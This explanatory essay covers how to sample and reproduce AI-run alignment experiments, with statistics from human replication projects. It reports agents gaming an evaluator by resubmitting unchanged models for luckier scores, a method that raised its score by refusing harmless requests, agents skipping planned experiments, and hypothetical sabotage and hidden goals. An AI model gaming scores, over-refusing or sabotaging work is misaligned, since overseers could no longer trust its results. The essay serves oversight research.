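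Researchers could redo all ten experiments successfully without changing that 10%, because they would be relying on the same assumption. The laboratory would learn more from one experiment that tested the assumption. Human reproduction does remove the correlation that comes from the agents' shared training and weights, but not the correlation that comes from shared methods or from biases that researchers have in common.

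In most sciences, people eventually discover errors of judgement. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research can't count on this, because deploying a dangerous model may be what reveals that a safety assessment was overconfident.

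These are arguments more than measurements, and not everyone is as pessimistic. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith also thinks evaluation is a serious obstacle, but he regards much of the empirical work as normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects more trouble with conceptual research, where the main test is whether people find the reasoning convincing. He also distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. Reproducing a random sample does some of both, because the sample's failure rate is evidence about the agents that ran the other experiments, though only for the kinds of error that reproduction can reveal.

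### Is the model safer, or only the score higher?

Anthropic's largest public experiment in automated alignment research is a good test of the argument because its results are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

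Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model with it for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The score combined three to five public benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The best method for each problem closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

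Redoing the winning runs would be worthwhile because their scores are probably somewhat too high. Each winner was typically the best of about 150 noisy evaluations, and retraining with new seeds would show how much the noise inflated its score. A monitor also found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent had deliberately exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. Re-implementation should also be feasible, because agents had to describe each method in a short paper before training, and another monitor rejected methods whose code did not match the paper.

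But even a perfect reproduction would confirm only that the benchmark scores rose, not that the model had become safer. For example, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents had never seen, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model did worse than with no training. Anyone who retrained the model and measured it on the original benchmark would presumably have confirmed the gain.

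A model can also get a good score by refusing more requests. In a week-long run on a larger model, one submission scored 48, while the eventual winner scored 21.6. The evaluator rejected the higher-scoring submission because the model had started refusing too many harmless requests. The evaluator could catch this only because the researchers had anticipated the trick and built a check for it.

Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues and reply that, in their study, an objective benchmark decides whether a method works, not a fallible person. They also put the results through three harder tests:

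- **Withheld benchmarks.** The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, for all ten kinds of misbehaviour.
- **Multi-turn audits.** A tool called Petri has one AI model invent new scenarios to provoke misbehaviour in another over several turns of conversation. The selected methods reduced misbehaviour in almost every case.
- **Larger models.** The gains persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

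This is strong evidence that the agents had not merely learned the quirks of their benchmarks. The tests are replications with new data, and the audits also change the measure, as the bottom row of the table requires. Both are much more informative than repeating the original runs would have been.

But they do not establish whether the models are safe. Some of the withheld benchmarks closely resemble the ones the agents optimised. For example, the withheld test for power-seeking used unseen games from the same collection. In the audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and judged the behaviour, so a blind spot common to Claude models could affect both the research and the test of it. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of correlation.

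Some evidence also suggests that higher benchmark scores stop predicting better audit results near the top of the leaderboard. On the audit's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a middling method 5.4 and the winning method 5.7. The winning method was apparently no safer than the middling one, although Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two kinds of misbehaviour and treat this as an open question.

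An audit also stops being an independent test once agents optimise for it. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in audit score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This time the agents were optimising the audit score, so the 65% is more like the original benchmark gains than the tests that followed them.

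Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Redoing the winning runs would have the same limits. To check a claim that a model has become less deceptive, a researcher would do better to design a new test of deception, preferably without looking at the benchmarks the agents used.

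## What have replication projects in human science taught?

For more than a decade, scientists have been redoing one another's published work on a large scale. The big projects cover fields such as psychology, economics and biology, where the data come from people, animals or cells. None covers AI-run experiments, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often AI agents are wrong. The projects are more useful for learning how to carry out replications, because the people who ran them had to choose studies, redo them, and decide what a mismatch meant.

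### The projects and their results

The Open Science Collaboration, a network of researchers organised by the psychologist Brian Nosek, published the first of these projects in 2015. Teams of volunteers chose studies from a pool of papers published in three leading psychology journals in 2008, and repeated 100 of them with new participants. The teams judged that they had replicated the original finding in 39% of cases, the figure that The New York Times (2026) gives as the project's result. Statistical significance is the more common test. A result is significant if data at least this extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Of the replications, 36% had significant results, compared with 97% of the original studies.

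In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 experiments that two top journals had published between 2011 and 2014. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 11 of them, or 61%. A sample of 18 is too small to show whether economics is more reliable than psychology, because the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 80%.

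According to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021), the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology selected 53 papers from 2010 to 2012 for their influence, choosing among the most cited and most widely read. It planned to repeat 193 experiments, mainly those behind each paper's central conclusions, and completed 50. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that 42 of 97 positive effects (43%) were significant again in the same direction. If the original results were accurate, about 87% should have been, given the sample sizes, so chance in the replications can't explain most of the shortfall.

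SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) is the largest of the projects. The US defence research agency DARPA funded it, and 865 researchers took part. They sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers on data that the original researchers had not used. With each paper given equal weight, 49% replicated with a statistically significant result and the same pattern as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

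Some of this shrinkage comes from selection. Journals prefer positive results, and these projects mostly chose positive results to repeat. An effect that chance has inflated is more likely to reach significance, and a repeat is unlikely to be inflated in the same way. The cancer project also included a few effects that the original researchers had reported as null, and 80% of those held up on most of the criteria, against 40% of the positive ones. A laboratory that samples all its finished experiments, including those that found nothing, should therefore expect a higher success rate than these projects had, even if its agents are no more reliable than human scientists.

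The samples also stopped being random as the projects went on. SCORE drew 1,500 papers for possible replication, but its researchers started on only 198, depending on who was available and what the work would cost, and finished 164. At the cancer project's completion rate, a laboratory that drew 60 experiments would finish about 16. If these were the 16 easiest, the laboratory could infer little from them about the other 44, and even less about the experiments outside the sample.

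### How much depends on shared code and data

A separate team in SCORE checked whether repeating a paper's original analysis on the original data gives the reported numbers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers the team examined. The researchers tested 143 papers and got at least approximately the reported result for 74% of them.

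When authors had shared both data and code, which makes the check close to a re-run, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately and 77% precisely. When researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as census records, the figures fell to 38% and 11%. In the intermediate case, where researchers had to write their own code to analyse the data, they got exactly the published numbers less than half of the time, The New York Times reports.

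Authors who share their code may also be more careful, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. But carelessness alone seems unlikely to raise the failure rate from 9% to 62%. Many of the extra failures are probably false alarms, in which the published number was right but the researchers checking it could not retrace how the authors had reached it. An AI laboratory would have the same problem interpreting its own failure rate. A rise from 10% to 30% over a year could mean that its agents were making more mistakes or that they were leaving worse records.

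SCORE's results also give little reason to expect an easy check to predict the result of a harder one. Different measures of a paper's credibility were only weakly related. Similarly, in AutoSOTA's code repositories, a successful re-run was almost no evidence that the code was faithful. Human forecasters did better, predicting which claims would replicate with 76% to 78% accuracy, compared with about 50% for always guessing the same answer. Such forecasts can help decide which claims to check first, but almost a quarter of them were wrong.

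### One result, several verdicts

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raises accuracy by 2.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of one point. A researcher re-implements the experiment and finds a gain of 0.8 points with the same margin. Whether this counts as a successful replication depends on the criterion. The table applies the cancer project's seven criteria to this example and shows how many of the project's positive, numerical results met each one.

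| Criterion | Cancer results that passed | The agent's 2.0-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both effects are in the same direction | 79% | Pass |
| Both sets of data combined give a significant effect | 62% | Pass |
| The new effect is in the range the original predicts for a repeat | 58% | Pass |
| The new effect is significant and in the same direction | 43% | Fail |
| The new effect is within the original's margin of error | 43% | Fail |
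| The original effect is within the new margin of error | 18% | Fail |
| The new effect is at least as large as the original | 3% | Fail |

The lenient criteria have known weaknesses. A repeat that produced pure noise would match the original result's direction half of the time. Combining the data counts the original evidence again, along with any bias in it. The predicted range is wider when the original result is less precise, so, as Errington and colleagues point out, the most uncertain findings are the hardest to contradict. The strict criteria can be unfair to the original result, because about half of all repeats would find a smaller effect even if the original estimate were perfectly accurate.

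Tyner and colleagues compared 13 criteria for successful replication and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion. Asking the replicators for their own judgement did not solve this problem, because their verdicts almost always matched whether the result was statistically significant, though other researchers might have judged differently.

No criterion is right for every purpose. A laboratory that only needs to choose between two training methods may care only about which is better. But if the new method doubles the cost of training, a gain of 0.8 points may be too small to justify it, and the laboratory should then count the reproduction as a failure even though the direction of the effect is right. Whichever criterion it uses, the laboratory should choose it before anyone sees a result, because a team that wants a success can usually find some criterion that gives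 it one. Scientists have often been vague even about basic terms. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* covered 49 large reproducibility efforts, of which only 23 clearly defined "reproducibility".

The cancer project dealt with this by having outside reviewers approve each protocol and analysis plan before the experiments began. Afterward, reviewers checked whether the team had followed the plan, and the project told them to ignore whether the replication had succeeded. The same practice would work for AI-run experiments with almost no change. An AI laboratory could also resolve borderline cases more easily, because collecting more data on small models takes little compute. Four times as many training runs would halve the margin of error in the example. If the gain stayed at 0.8 points, it would then be clearly above zero and clearly below 2.0. That would resolve most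 of the disagreement between the criteria by showing that the method helps, but by less than the agent reported.

### How far competent people differ on the same data

Two people can also disagree because they analyse the same data in different, defensible ways. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, measured how often this happens in Multi100, part of SCORE. They took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave it, with the original data, to at least five analysts. The 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses. Each analyst used whatever method seemed best, whether or not it matched the original, and reported one main result.

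Of the reanalyses, 74% led to the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The effect sizes varied more than the conclusions. Only 34% fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% within 0.20. Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and a majority did for 80.

Lack of skill does not seem to explain the differing results. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly were no closer to the original results, though few rated it low. When other researchers graded a subset of the analyses, those with the best grades agreed with the original conclusions slightly less often than those with middling grades. Mistakes in the published numbers are not the main cause either, because the organisers had left out studies whose results they could not reproduce by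 following the published procedure. The analysts had also seen the original papers, which probably pulled some towards the published answer, though some may have hoped to find a different one.

If one competent person reanalyses an experiment and reaches a different conclusion, that alone is weak evidence of a mistake. Agreement with the original doesn't measure skill either. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) found that an AI system agreed with the original conclusions more often than human analysts did, but they warn that it may simply have stuck more closely to the papers.

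How much analysts' conclusions will vary for an AI-run experiment depends on the research question. In Multi100, every analyst supported the original conclusion in nearly half of the experimental studies, compared with less than a third of the observational ones. If an agent trains a model with and without duplicate reviews, an analyst has few choices to make beyond how to average the scores. If the agent instead searches a year of chat logs to find out whether users trust the model more than they used to, an analyst has to decide what counts as trust, which users to include, and how to allow for changes in the product. For observational work like this, the laboratory should specify the analysis in advance or ask several people to do it.

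### What a failed reproduction means

An attempt to reproduce a correct result can fail for many reasons. *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a 2026 press release on SCORE, mentions incomplete documentation, mistakes by the person redoing the work, and differences between computers. According to *The reliability of replications*, even data that ought to be identical can differ because a new version of a program reads the file differently.

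In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a few groups already had working. He found that no laboratory succeeded by using published descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had all been in personal contact with people who had built one, though such contact did not guarantee success. The builders knew things that they had not written down, and in some cases did not realise they knew.

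The laser builders could tell when they had failed, because a working laser produces a powerful beam. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins contrasts this with early attempts to detect gravitational waves. Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but other physicists who built detectors did not. They could not tell whether their detectors were good enough without knowing whether there were waves strong enough to detect, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress. When nobody knows the right answer, each side can blame a failed replication on the other's experiment.

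In the cancer project, too, none of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for Errington and colleagues to write a protocol without questions for the original authors. One paper did not explain how its authors had decided which areas of stained tissue counted as positive, so the replicators had to guess. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help at all or did not reply. Once laboratory work had started, two thirds of the protocols still needed changes, and the team could make only 41% of those changes.

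Much AI research is more like laser building than like early gravitational-wave research. If an agent claims to have made a training script twice as fast, anyone can time it. The regress is a bigger problem for claims such as "this model has no hidden goal". If one test finds signs of a hidden goal and another does not, either test could be wrong, and nobody has an independent answer to check them against. Researchers can partly get around this by trying both tests on models in which they have planted a hidden goal, though a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

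How much a failure should worry a laboratory depends on three quantities: how common flaws are, how often a reproduction catches them, and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose that 20% of AI-run experiments are flawed, that a reproduction fails for 80% of the flawed ones, and that it also fails for 15% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 experiments, 200 are flawed, and 160 of these fail. The other 800 are sound, but 120 of them fail as well. The probability that a failed experiment is really flawed is

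160 / (160 + 120) ≈ 57%.

A failure to reproduce raises the probability that an experiment is flawed from 20% to 57%, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to conclude that there is a flaw. A success is more conclusive, because only 40 of the 720 experiments that reproduce are flawed, so the probability falls from 20% to about 6%. The failure rate of 28% is also well above the true error rate of 20%, and the laboratory has to correct for this before it reports an error rate.

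These inputs are assumptions, and changing them changes the answer considerably. If only 5% of experiments were flawed, just 22% of failures would reflect a real flaw, so as the agents improve, a larger share of failures will be false alarms. If the laboratory instead kept flaws at 20% but cut false alarms from 15% to 5%, the share of failures that reflect a real flaw would rise from 57% to 80%.

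Human replication projects give a rough idea of which false-alarm rates are realistic. In Multi100, 26% of reanalyses did not support the original conclusion, so a false-alarm rate of 15% does not look too high when analysts are free to choose their methods. It is probably too high for a plain re-run, because only 9% of the SCORE papers with shared data and code failed to reproduce even approximately, and some of those failures must have been due to real errors.

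### Finding out why a reproduction failed

The simplest response to a failure is to have someone else try again. If the two attempts went wrong independently, 128 of the 160 flawed experiments and 18 of the 120 sound ones would fail a second time, so an experiment that failed twice would have an 88% probability of being flawed. In practice the probability would be lower, because two people working from the same incomplete description will tend to be misled by the same omission. Results from Multi100 suggest that disagreements cluster in this way. If they had been spread randomly over the claims, all five analysts would have agreed with the original conclusion about 22% of the time. The actual figure was 34%, so the disagreements were concentrated on particular claims.

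A second attempt helps more if it comes with new information. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* reports that the economists Chang and Li reproduced 33% of 67 papers on their own and 43% with the authors' help. That help therefore resolved about one in seven of the original failures.

Repeating only the failures can mislead the laboratory, however. If it cleared every experiment that passed on the second try, it would clear 32 flawed ones. That would leave 146 double failures, and the apparent error rate would drop from 28%, which is too high, to about 15%, which is too low. The second researcher should look for the cause of the mismatch, and the laboratory should keep both results on file.

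AI-run experiments have their greatest advantage over human ones in finding the cause of a failed replication. A biologist's record contains only what the biologist thought to write down. An agent that works on a computer acts by issuing commands, and the software around it can save every command, file and setting, including details nobody would have thought to mention. Very little of the unwritten skill Collins described can go unrecorded in such an experiment. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) expects automation to make science more reproducible, but warns that it could also automate error and calls for complete provenance, meaning a full history of how each result was produced.

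With a full record, the researcher can trace a mismatch by swapping one part at a time, first running the new code on the agent's data, then the agent's code on the new data. When a run takes an hour, this answers in a day or two the kind of question the cancer researchers spent months asking authors. Even a damaged record is useful. In *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018*, code that no longer ran still helped researchers reconstruct results, because it showed which data the original authors had left out and the order of their steps.

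To keep a re-implementation independent, though, the researcher should write down its result before opening the agent's record.

Some AI experiments are hard to re-run. Nobody will repeat a training run that used thousands of chips for a month just to check whether the result depended on the random seed. An experiment on a commercial model may become impossible to re-run when the developer withdraws the model. Tyner and colleagues describe the same difficulty in human science. If a 2009 study of American voters used President Obama as an example, a replicator today has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president, and the choice depends on what the original claim was about. If a finding about one model does not hold for its successor, the agent may have been wrong, or the models may differ. The laboratory should therefore treat a test on the successor as a replication with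 new data, and not count a failure to replicate as an error in the original experiment.

Some disagreements will remain even after all the checks are done. In 1976, archaeologists discovered an ancient camp at Monte Verde in Chile, which they dated to about 14,500 years ago. An independent team reported in 2026 that people had lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago, but the original researchers dispute the new dates, according to The New York Times. Scientists can leave such a question open for years, but a laboratory that has to decide next week whether to use a training method can't wait that long for an answer.

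Although an AI agent has no reputation to defend, the researcher who commissioned the experiment may have built a project on it, and the person who failed to reproduce it may not want to admit a mistake. Before any dispute arises, the laboratory should therefore name someone with no interest in the result to settle it. The two sides could then agree on one further experiment and write down beforehand which result would change their minds. Cases that are still open should stay in the count as unresolved. If 45 of 60 experiments reproduce, eight turn out to be wrong and seven remain in dispute, the laboratory should report an error rate between 13% and 25% for the sample.

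## How many experiments must be redone, and how should they be chosen?

An error rate of 13% to 25% describes only the 60 experiments that the laboratory redid. What the laboratory can infer about the other 940 depends on what it wants to know. The table gives the smallest random sample needed for each of four aims, for laboratories whose agents finish 1,000 or 100,000 experiments a month. The figures assume, too optimistically, that a reproduction fails if and only if the original was flawed.

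| Aim | Redone out of 1,000 | Redone out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A 99% chance of drawing at least one flawed experiment, if 5% are flawed | 86 | 90 |
| 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are flawed, if every reproduction succeeds | 57 | 59 |
| An estimate of the error rate to within three percentage points, if it is near 10% | 278 | 383 |
| Catching 90% of the flawed experiments | 900 | 90,000 |

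If there are a hundred times as many experiments, the first two aims need almost no extra work, the third needs about 100 more reproductions, and the last needs a hundred times as many reproductions as before.

### The chance of drawing a flawed experiment

If a share p of the experiments are flawed, one random draw gives a sound experiment with probability 1 − p, and n draws give nothing but sound ones with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one flawed experiment is therefore

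1 − (1 − p)^n.

To make that chance at least D, the laboratory needs n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p) draws, rounded up. For a 99% chance when 5% of experiments are flawed, this is ln 0.01 / ln 0.95 = 89.8, or 90 draws. Bodkin and colleagues give the same figure in a table of how many comprehension audits a company would need, along with 44 for a failure rate of 10% and 17 for 25%. At 1%, the formula gives 459. (A list of only 1,000 experiments needs slightly fewer draws, because every sound experiment that comes off the list leaves a higher proportion of flawed ones on it.)

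This calculation suits a scheme like the one Bodkin and colleagues propose, in which a single failed audit is enough to trigger closer scrutiny. It is much more useful for detecting things that should never happen, such as an agent reporting a result that no run produced, than for detecting ordinary mistakes. If a laboratory already knows that about 10% of its experiments contain some error, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them 99.8% of the time, and the laboratory will learn nothing new from finding it.

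Redoing a flawed experiment may not reveal its flaw. If 5% of experiments are flawed and reproductions reveal only 80% of flaws, each reproduction has a 4% chance of exposing one, and the laboratory must redo 113 experiments instead of 90.

### When every reproduction succeeds

Suppose all 60 reproductions succeed. If 5% of the experiments were flawed, the chance of this would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so an error rate of 5% or more is hard to reconcile with the result.

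A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. After n trials with no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n, or 5% for 60 trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without a death or complication, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. The exact limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 4.9% for 60 trials.

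A clean sample of 60 is compatible with anywhere from zero to almost 50 flawed experiments among the month's 1,000. To lower the upper end of that range to 1%, or 10 experiments, the laboratory would need about 300 clean reproductions.

The reproduction would also need a check that a faulty experiment can fail. Sixty clean re-runs provide almost no evidence about coding bugs, because a re-run repeats them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar problem with an AI judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no statistical correction can recover the true failure rate from such a result.

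A perfect score can be a warning sign. If re-implementation wrongly flags 15% of sound experiments, 60 sound experiments would all pass only about once in 17,000 attempts. A laboratory that got this result should check whether its researchers are really writing new code.

### The number redone and the share redone

If six of the 60 reproductions fail, the best estimate of the error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 20%. The width of the interval comes mainly from the standard error,

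√(p(1 − p) / n),

which is 3.9 percentage points here. The total number of experiments doesn't appear in the formula. Each draw has a 10% chance of landing on a flawed experiment whether the list has 1,000 entries or 100,000, so 60 draws are almost equally informative in both cases.

A sample that covers more of the list leaves less uncertainty. The finite population correction accounts for this by multiplying the standard error by √(1 − f), where f is the share of the list that the laboratory redoes. According to PEAS's *Finite Populations Corrections*, a guide for survey researchers, this shrinks the standard error by 0.5% for a sample of one in 100, 5% for one in ten and about 30% for one in two. For 60 experiments out of 1,000, the margin of error falls from 7.6 points to 7.4. The correction is valid only if the laboratory wants to describe this month's experiments, not if it wants to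 know how reliable its agents will be next month.

Sixty reproductions is a small sample for most purposes. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many, or 240. Detecting trends takes even more. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, a laboratory needs nearly 700 reproductions before the rise and as many after it. At 60 a month, that takes about two years, so monthly figures can reveal only large jumps.

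Dividing the errors by severity, as Chan and colleagues recommend for defects, leaves even fewer in each category. If 10% of experiments are flawed and one in five of those has a serious flaw, then 2% of all experiments have a serious flaw, and a sample of 60 has a 30% chance of including none of them.

Catching individual errors, however, depends on the share of experiments redone. A laboratory that redoes 6% of its experiments leaves about 94% of the flawed ones unchecked. If 10,000 of 100,000 experiments are flawed, a sample of 60 misses about 9,994 of them, although it estimates the error rate almost as well as before. That estimate can help a laboratory decide how far to trust its agents, or whether to spend a month improving them, but it doesn't show whether the experiment behind a particular decision is right.

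The share redone also matters when the laboratory fears a few disastrous experiments more than a general error rate. If an agent has sabotaged two of the 1,000 experiments, a sample of 60 misses both with probability (940/1,000) × (939/999), or 88%. Bańka and Chudziak (2026) study the same problem in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, where a reviewer has time to check only some of the claims in an AI-written document. If two of 80 claims are false, checking five misses both 88% of the time.

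Bańka and Chudziak then use Bayes' rule to work out how much a clean check should reassure the laboratory. If it starts at even odds that there is no sabotage, 60 clean reproductions raise the probability of no sabotage to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88), or 53%. Getting to 80% would take 500 reproductions, half of the month's work. Whether 80% is enough depends on the stakes. If relying on a sabotaged batch would do four times as much harm as a clean batch would do good, the expected harm of accepting the batch equals the expected benefit at exactly 80%. Random sampling is evidently a poor defence against rare sabotage, even with the perfect checks they assume.

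### Correcting for imperfect reproductions

False alarms and missed flaws can make the failure rate differ from the error rate. To estimate the error rate from the failure rate, a laboratory needs to know the sensitivity and specificity of its reproductions. Sensitivity is the share of flawed experiments for which the reproduction fails. Specificity is the share of sound experiments for which it succeeds, so a false-alarm rate of 15% means a specificity of 85%.

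Failures come partly from flawed experiments and partly from false alarms:

observed failure rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed failure rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen (1978) made this adjustment for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, and researchers now apply it to AI judges, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). In the earlier example, 28% of reproductions failed, the sensitivity was 0.80 and the specificity was 0.85. The true rate is (0.28 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65 = 20%.

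The correction removes the bias but widens the uncertainty. With 60 reproductions, the observed rate of 28% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Dividing by 0.65 increases the margin to about 17 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 37%. Sixty perfect reproductions would give a margin of 10 points, and it would take about 180 imperfect ones to reach the same precision.

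All this assumes that the laboratory knows its specificity. If specificity were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the same 28% would imply a true rate of 13%, and if it were 0.90, a true rate of 26%. One way to measure both sensitivity and specificity is to mix experiments with known answers in with the real ones. *DiscoveryAgent* did something similar to test whether AI audit agents help people find mistakes. It planted 36 errors in an agent-written paper and gave every participant the same corrupted version. If a laboratory included 20 experiments with planted flaws and its researchers caught 16 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with an interval from 58% to 92%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate that accounts for this extra uncertainty.

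Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, and sensitivity varies with the kind of error. So the corrected rate is best understood as the rate of errors that reproduction at the chosen depth can reveal.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one, because the denominator is then close to zero. Re-runs can easily have this problem. Among the 96 repositories that Shen and colleagues audited, re-running failed to reproduce the reported results for 71% of those whose code did not match the report, but also for 63% of the others. The denominator is 0.71 − 0.63 = 0.08, so the correction would multiply any sampling error by about 12.

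Low failure rates cause a different problem. With a specificity of 0.85, any observed failure rate below 15% gives a negative corrected estimate. The usual response is to report zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of peer reviews. But this pushes the average up, because it raises the negative estimates without lowering any others. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that corrected estimates were too high when the true rate was 5% or less and specificity was 95% or less.

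As agents improve, the formula becomes less useful, and the laboratory needs to reduce false alarms by finding out why each reproduction failed. This takes more work per experiment but is probably a better use of researchers' time than tripling the sample.

### What belongs on the list

Montaquila and Kalton, in *Sampling from Finite Populations*, describe the ideal sampling frame as a list with exactly one entry for each member of the population and nothing else. For AI-run experiments, the obvious list is the set of finished reports, but it omits the runs that an agent chose not to mention. There can be many of these, since the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks over two projects.

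The list should therefore cover every run that an agent launches, reported or not. The software that allocates computing time can write the list automatically, which is safer than relying on the agents or their supervisors.

However, if each run were listed separately, an experiment with 50 runs would be 50 times as likely to be drawn as an experiment with one. The laboratory can avoid this by grouping the runs that address the same question into one entry. The researcher who draws the entry then sees all the runs and can check whether the unreported ones would have changed the conclusion.

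The list of experiments to sample from needs to include abandoned ones. If the agents finished 1,000 experiments and gave up on another 250, a random sample of 60 will include about 12 abandoned ones. For these, the researcher must find out whether the agents had a good reason to stop or whether a bug made a promising idea look hopeless. The laboratory should report the two groups separately, because errors in abandoned experiments have different consequences.

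Sampling from the list can't reveal experiments that are missing from it. Montaquila and Kalton point out that compensating for missing members requires information from an outside source. A laboratory's record of computer use is one such source. If the listed runs account for only 90% of the GPU hours that agents used, some experiments are missing, though the record won't show whether they were worse than the rest.

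### When to draw

The draw should come after the agent has submitted its report and the laboratory has saved a copy that nobody can edit. If an agent or its supervisor knew in advance which experiments people would redo, those experiments might get extra care, and the estimated error rate would then be too low. Bodkin and colleagues take a similar precaution in their comprehension audits. The auditors do not tell the people responsible for the work about an audit while preparing for it, and then hold the meeting too soon for them to fill gaps in their understanding.

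If the laboratory draws the sample once a month, someone may have acted on a result weeks before it is selected. The laboratory's software could instead give each experiment an independent 6% chance of selection as soon as its report is final. The number selected would vary, mostly between 45 and 75 a month, but the researchers could start redoing each one at once.

### Drawing more where more is at stake

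Giving every experiment an equal chance of selection is simple, but it wastes effort if some experiments matter far more than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 experiments inform important decisions. A simple random sample of 60 would include about six of them. The laboratory could instead divide the list into important and routine experiments, which statisticians call strata, and draw 30 from each.

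Suppose six of the 30 important experiments and three of the 30 routine ones turn out to be flawed. An important experiment had a 30% chance of selection and a routine one only 3.3%, so the laboratory weights each experiment by one divided by its chance of selection. Each important experiment then stands for 3.3 experiments and each routine one for 30. The estimated number of flawed experiments is 6 × 3.3 + 3 × 30 = 110 out of 1,000, an error rate of 11%. The unweighted rate, nine out of 60 or 15%, is too high because the sample over-represents important experiments, which were flawed more often.

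This design finds about six flawed experiments among the important ones, while a simple random sample would find about one. However, it increases the margin of error on the overall rate from about 8 percentage points to 10. If a laboratory cared only about the overall rate, the most precise design would be Neyman allocation, which samples from each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. In this example, only eight of the 60 experiments sampled would then be important ones.

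The weights work only if every experiment has some chance of selection. If the laboratory excludes the most expensive experiments, weighting cannot correct for their absence, and the laboratory should say that its error rate does not cover them. It can also redo every experiment in a small, critical group. As PEAS explains, that group then adds no sampling error, because none of its results are inferred from a sample.

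Strata can also make the estimate more precise for the same effort, if they separate reliable work from unreliable work. In *Into the Unknown*, all the papers that passed the integrity check came from three of the nine agents. If a laboratory's agents differed this much, 60 papers spread evenly across the nine would give as precise an estimate as about 110 drawn at random from all the papers. Differences within a single laboratory are probably smaller, especially if everyone uses the same model.

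The kind of work may also matter. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) counted papers in which the agent had not carried out the experiments it planned. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the rate was 33% on CPU tasks and 13% on GPU tasks. For Anthropic's Claude Code, it was 13% and 21%. But a laboratory that can reproduce only 60 experiments can't use many strata, because even dividing them by three agents and two kinds of work would leave only ten experiments in each stratum.

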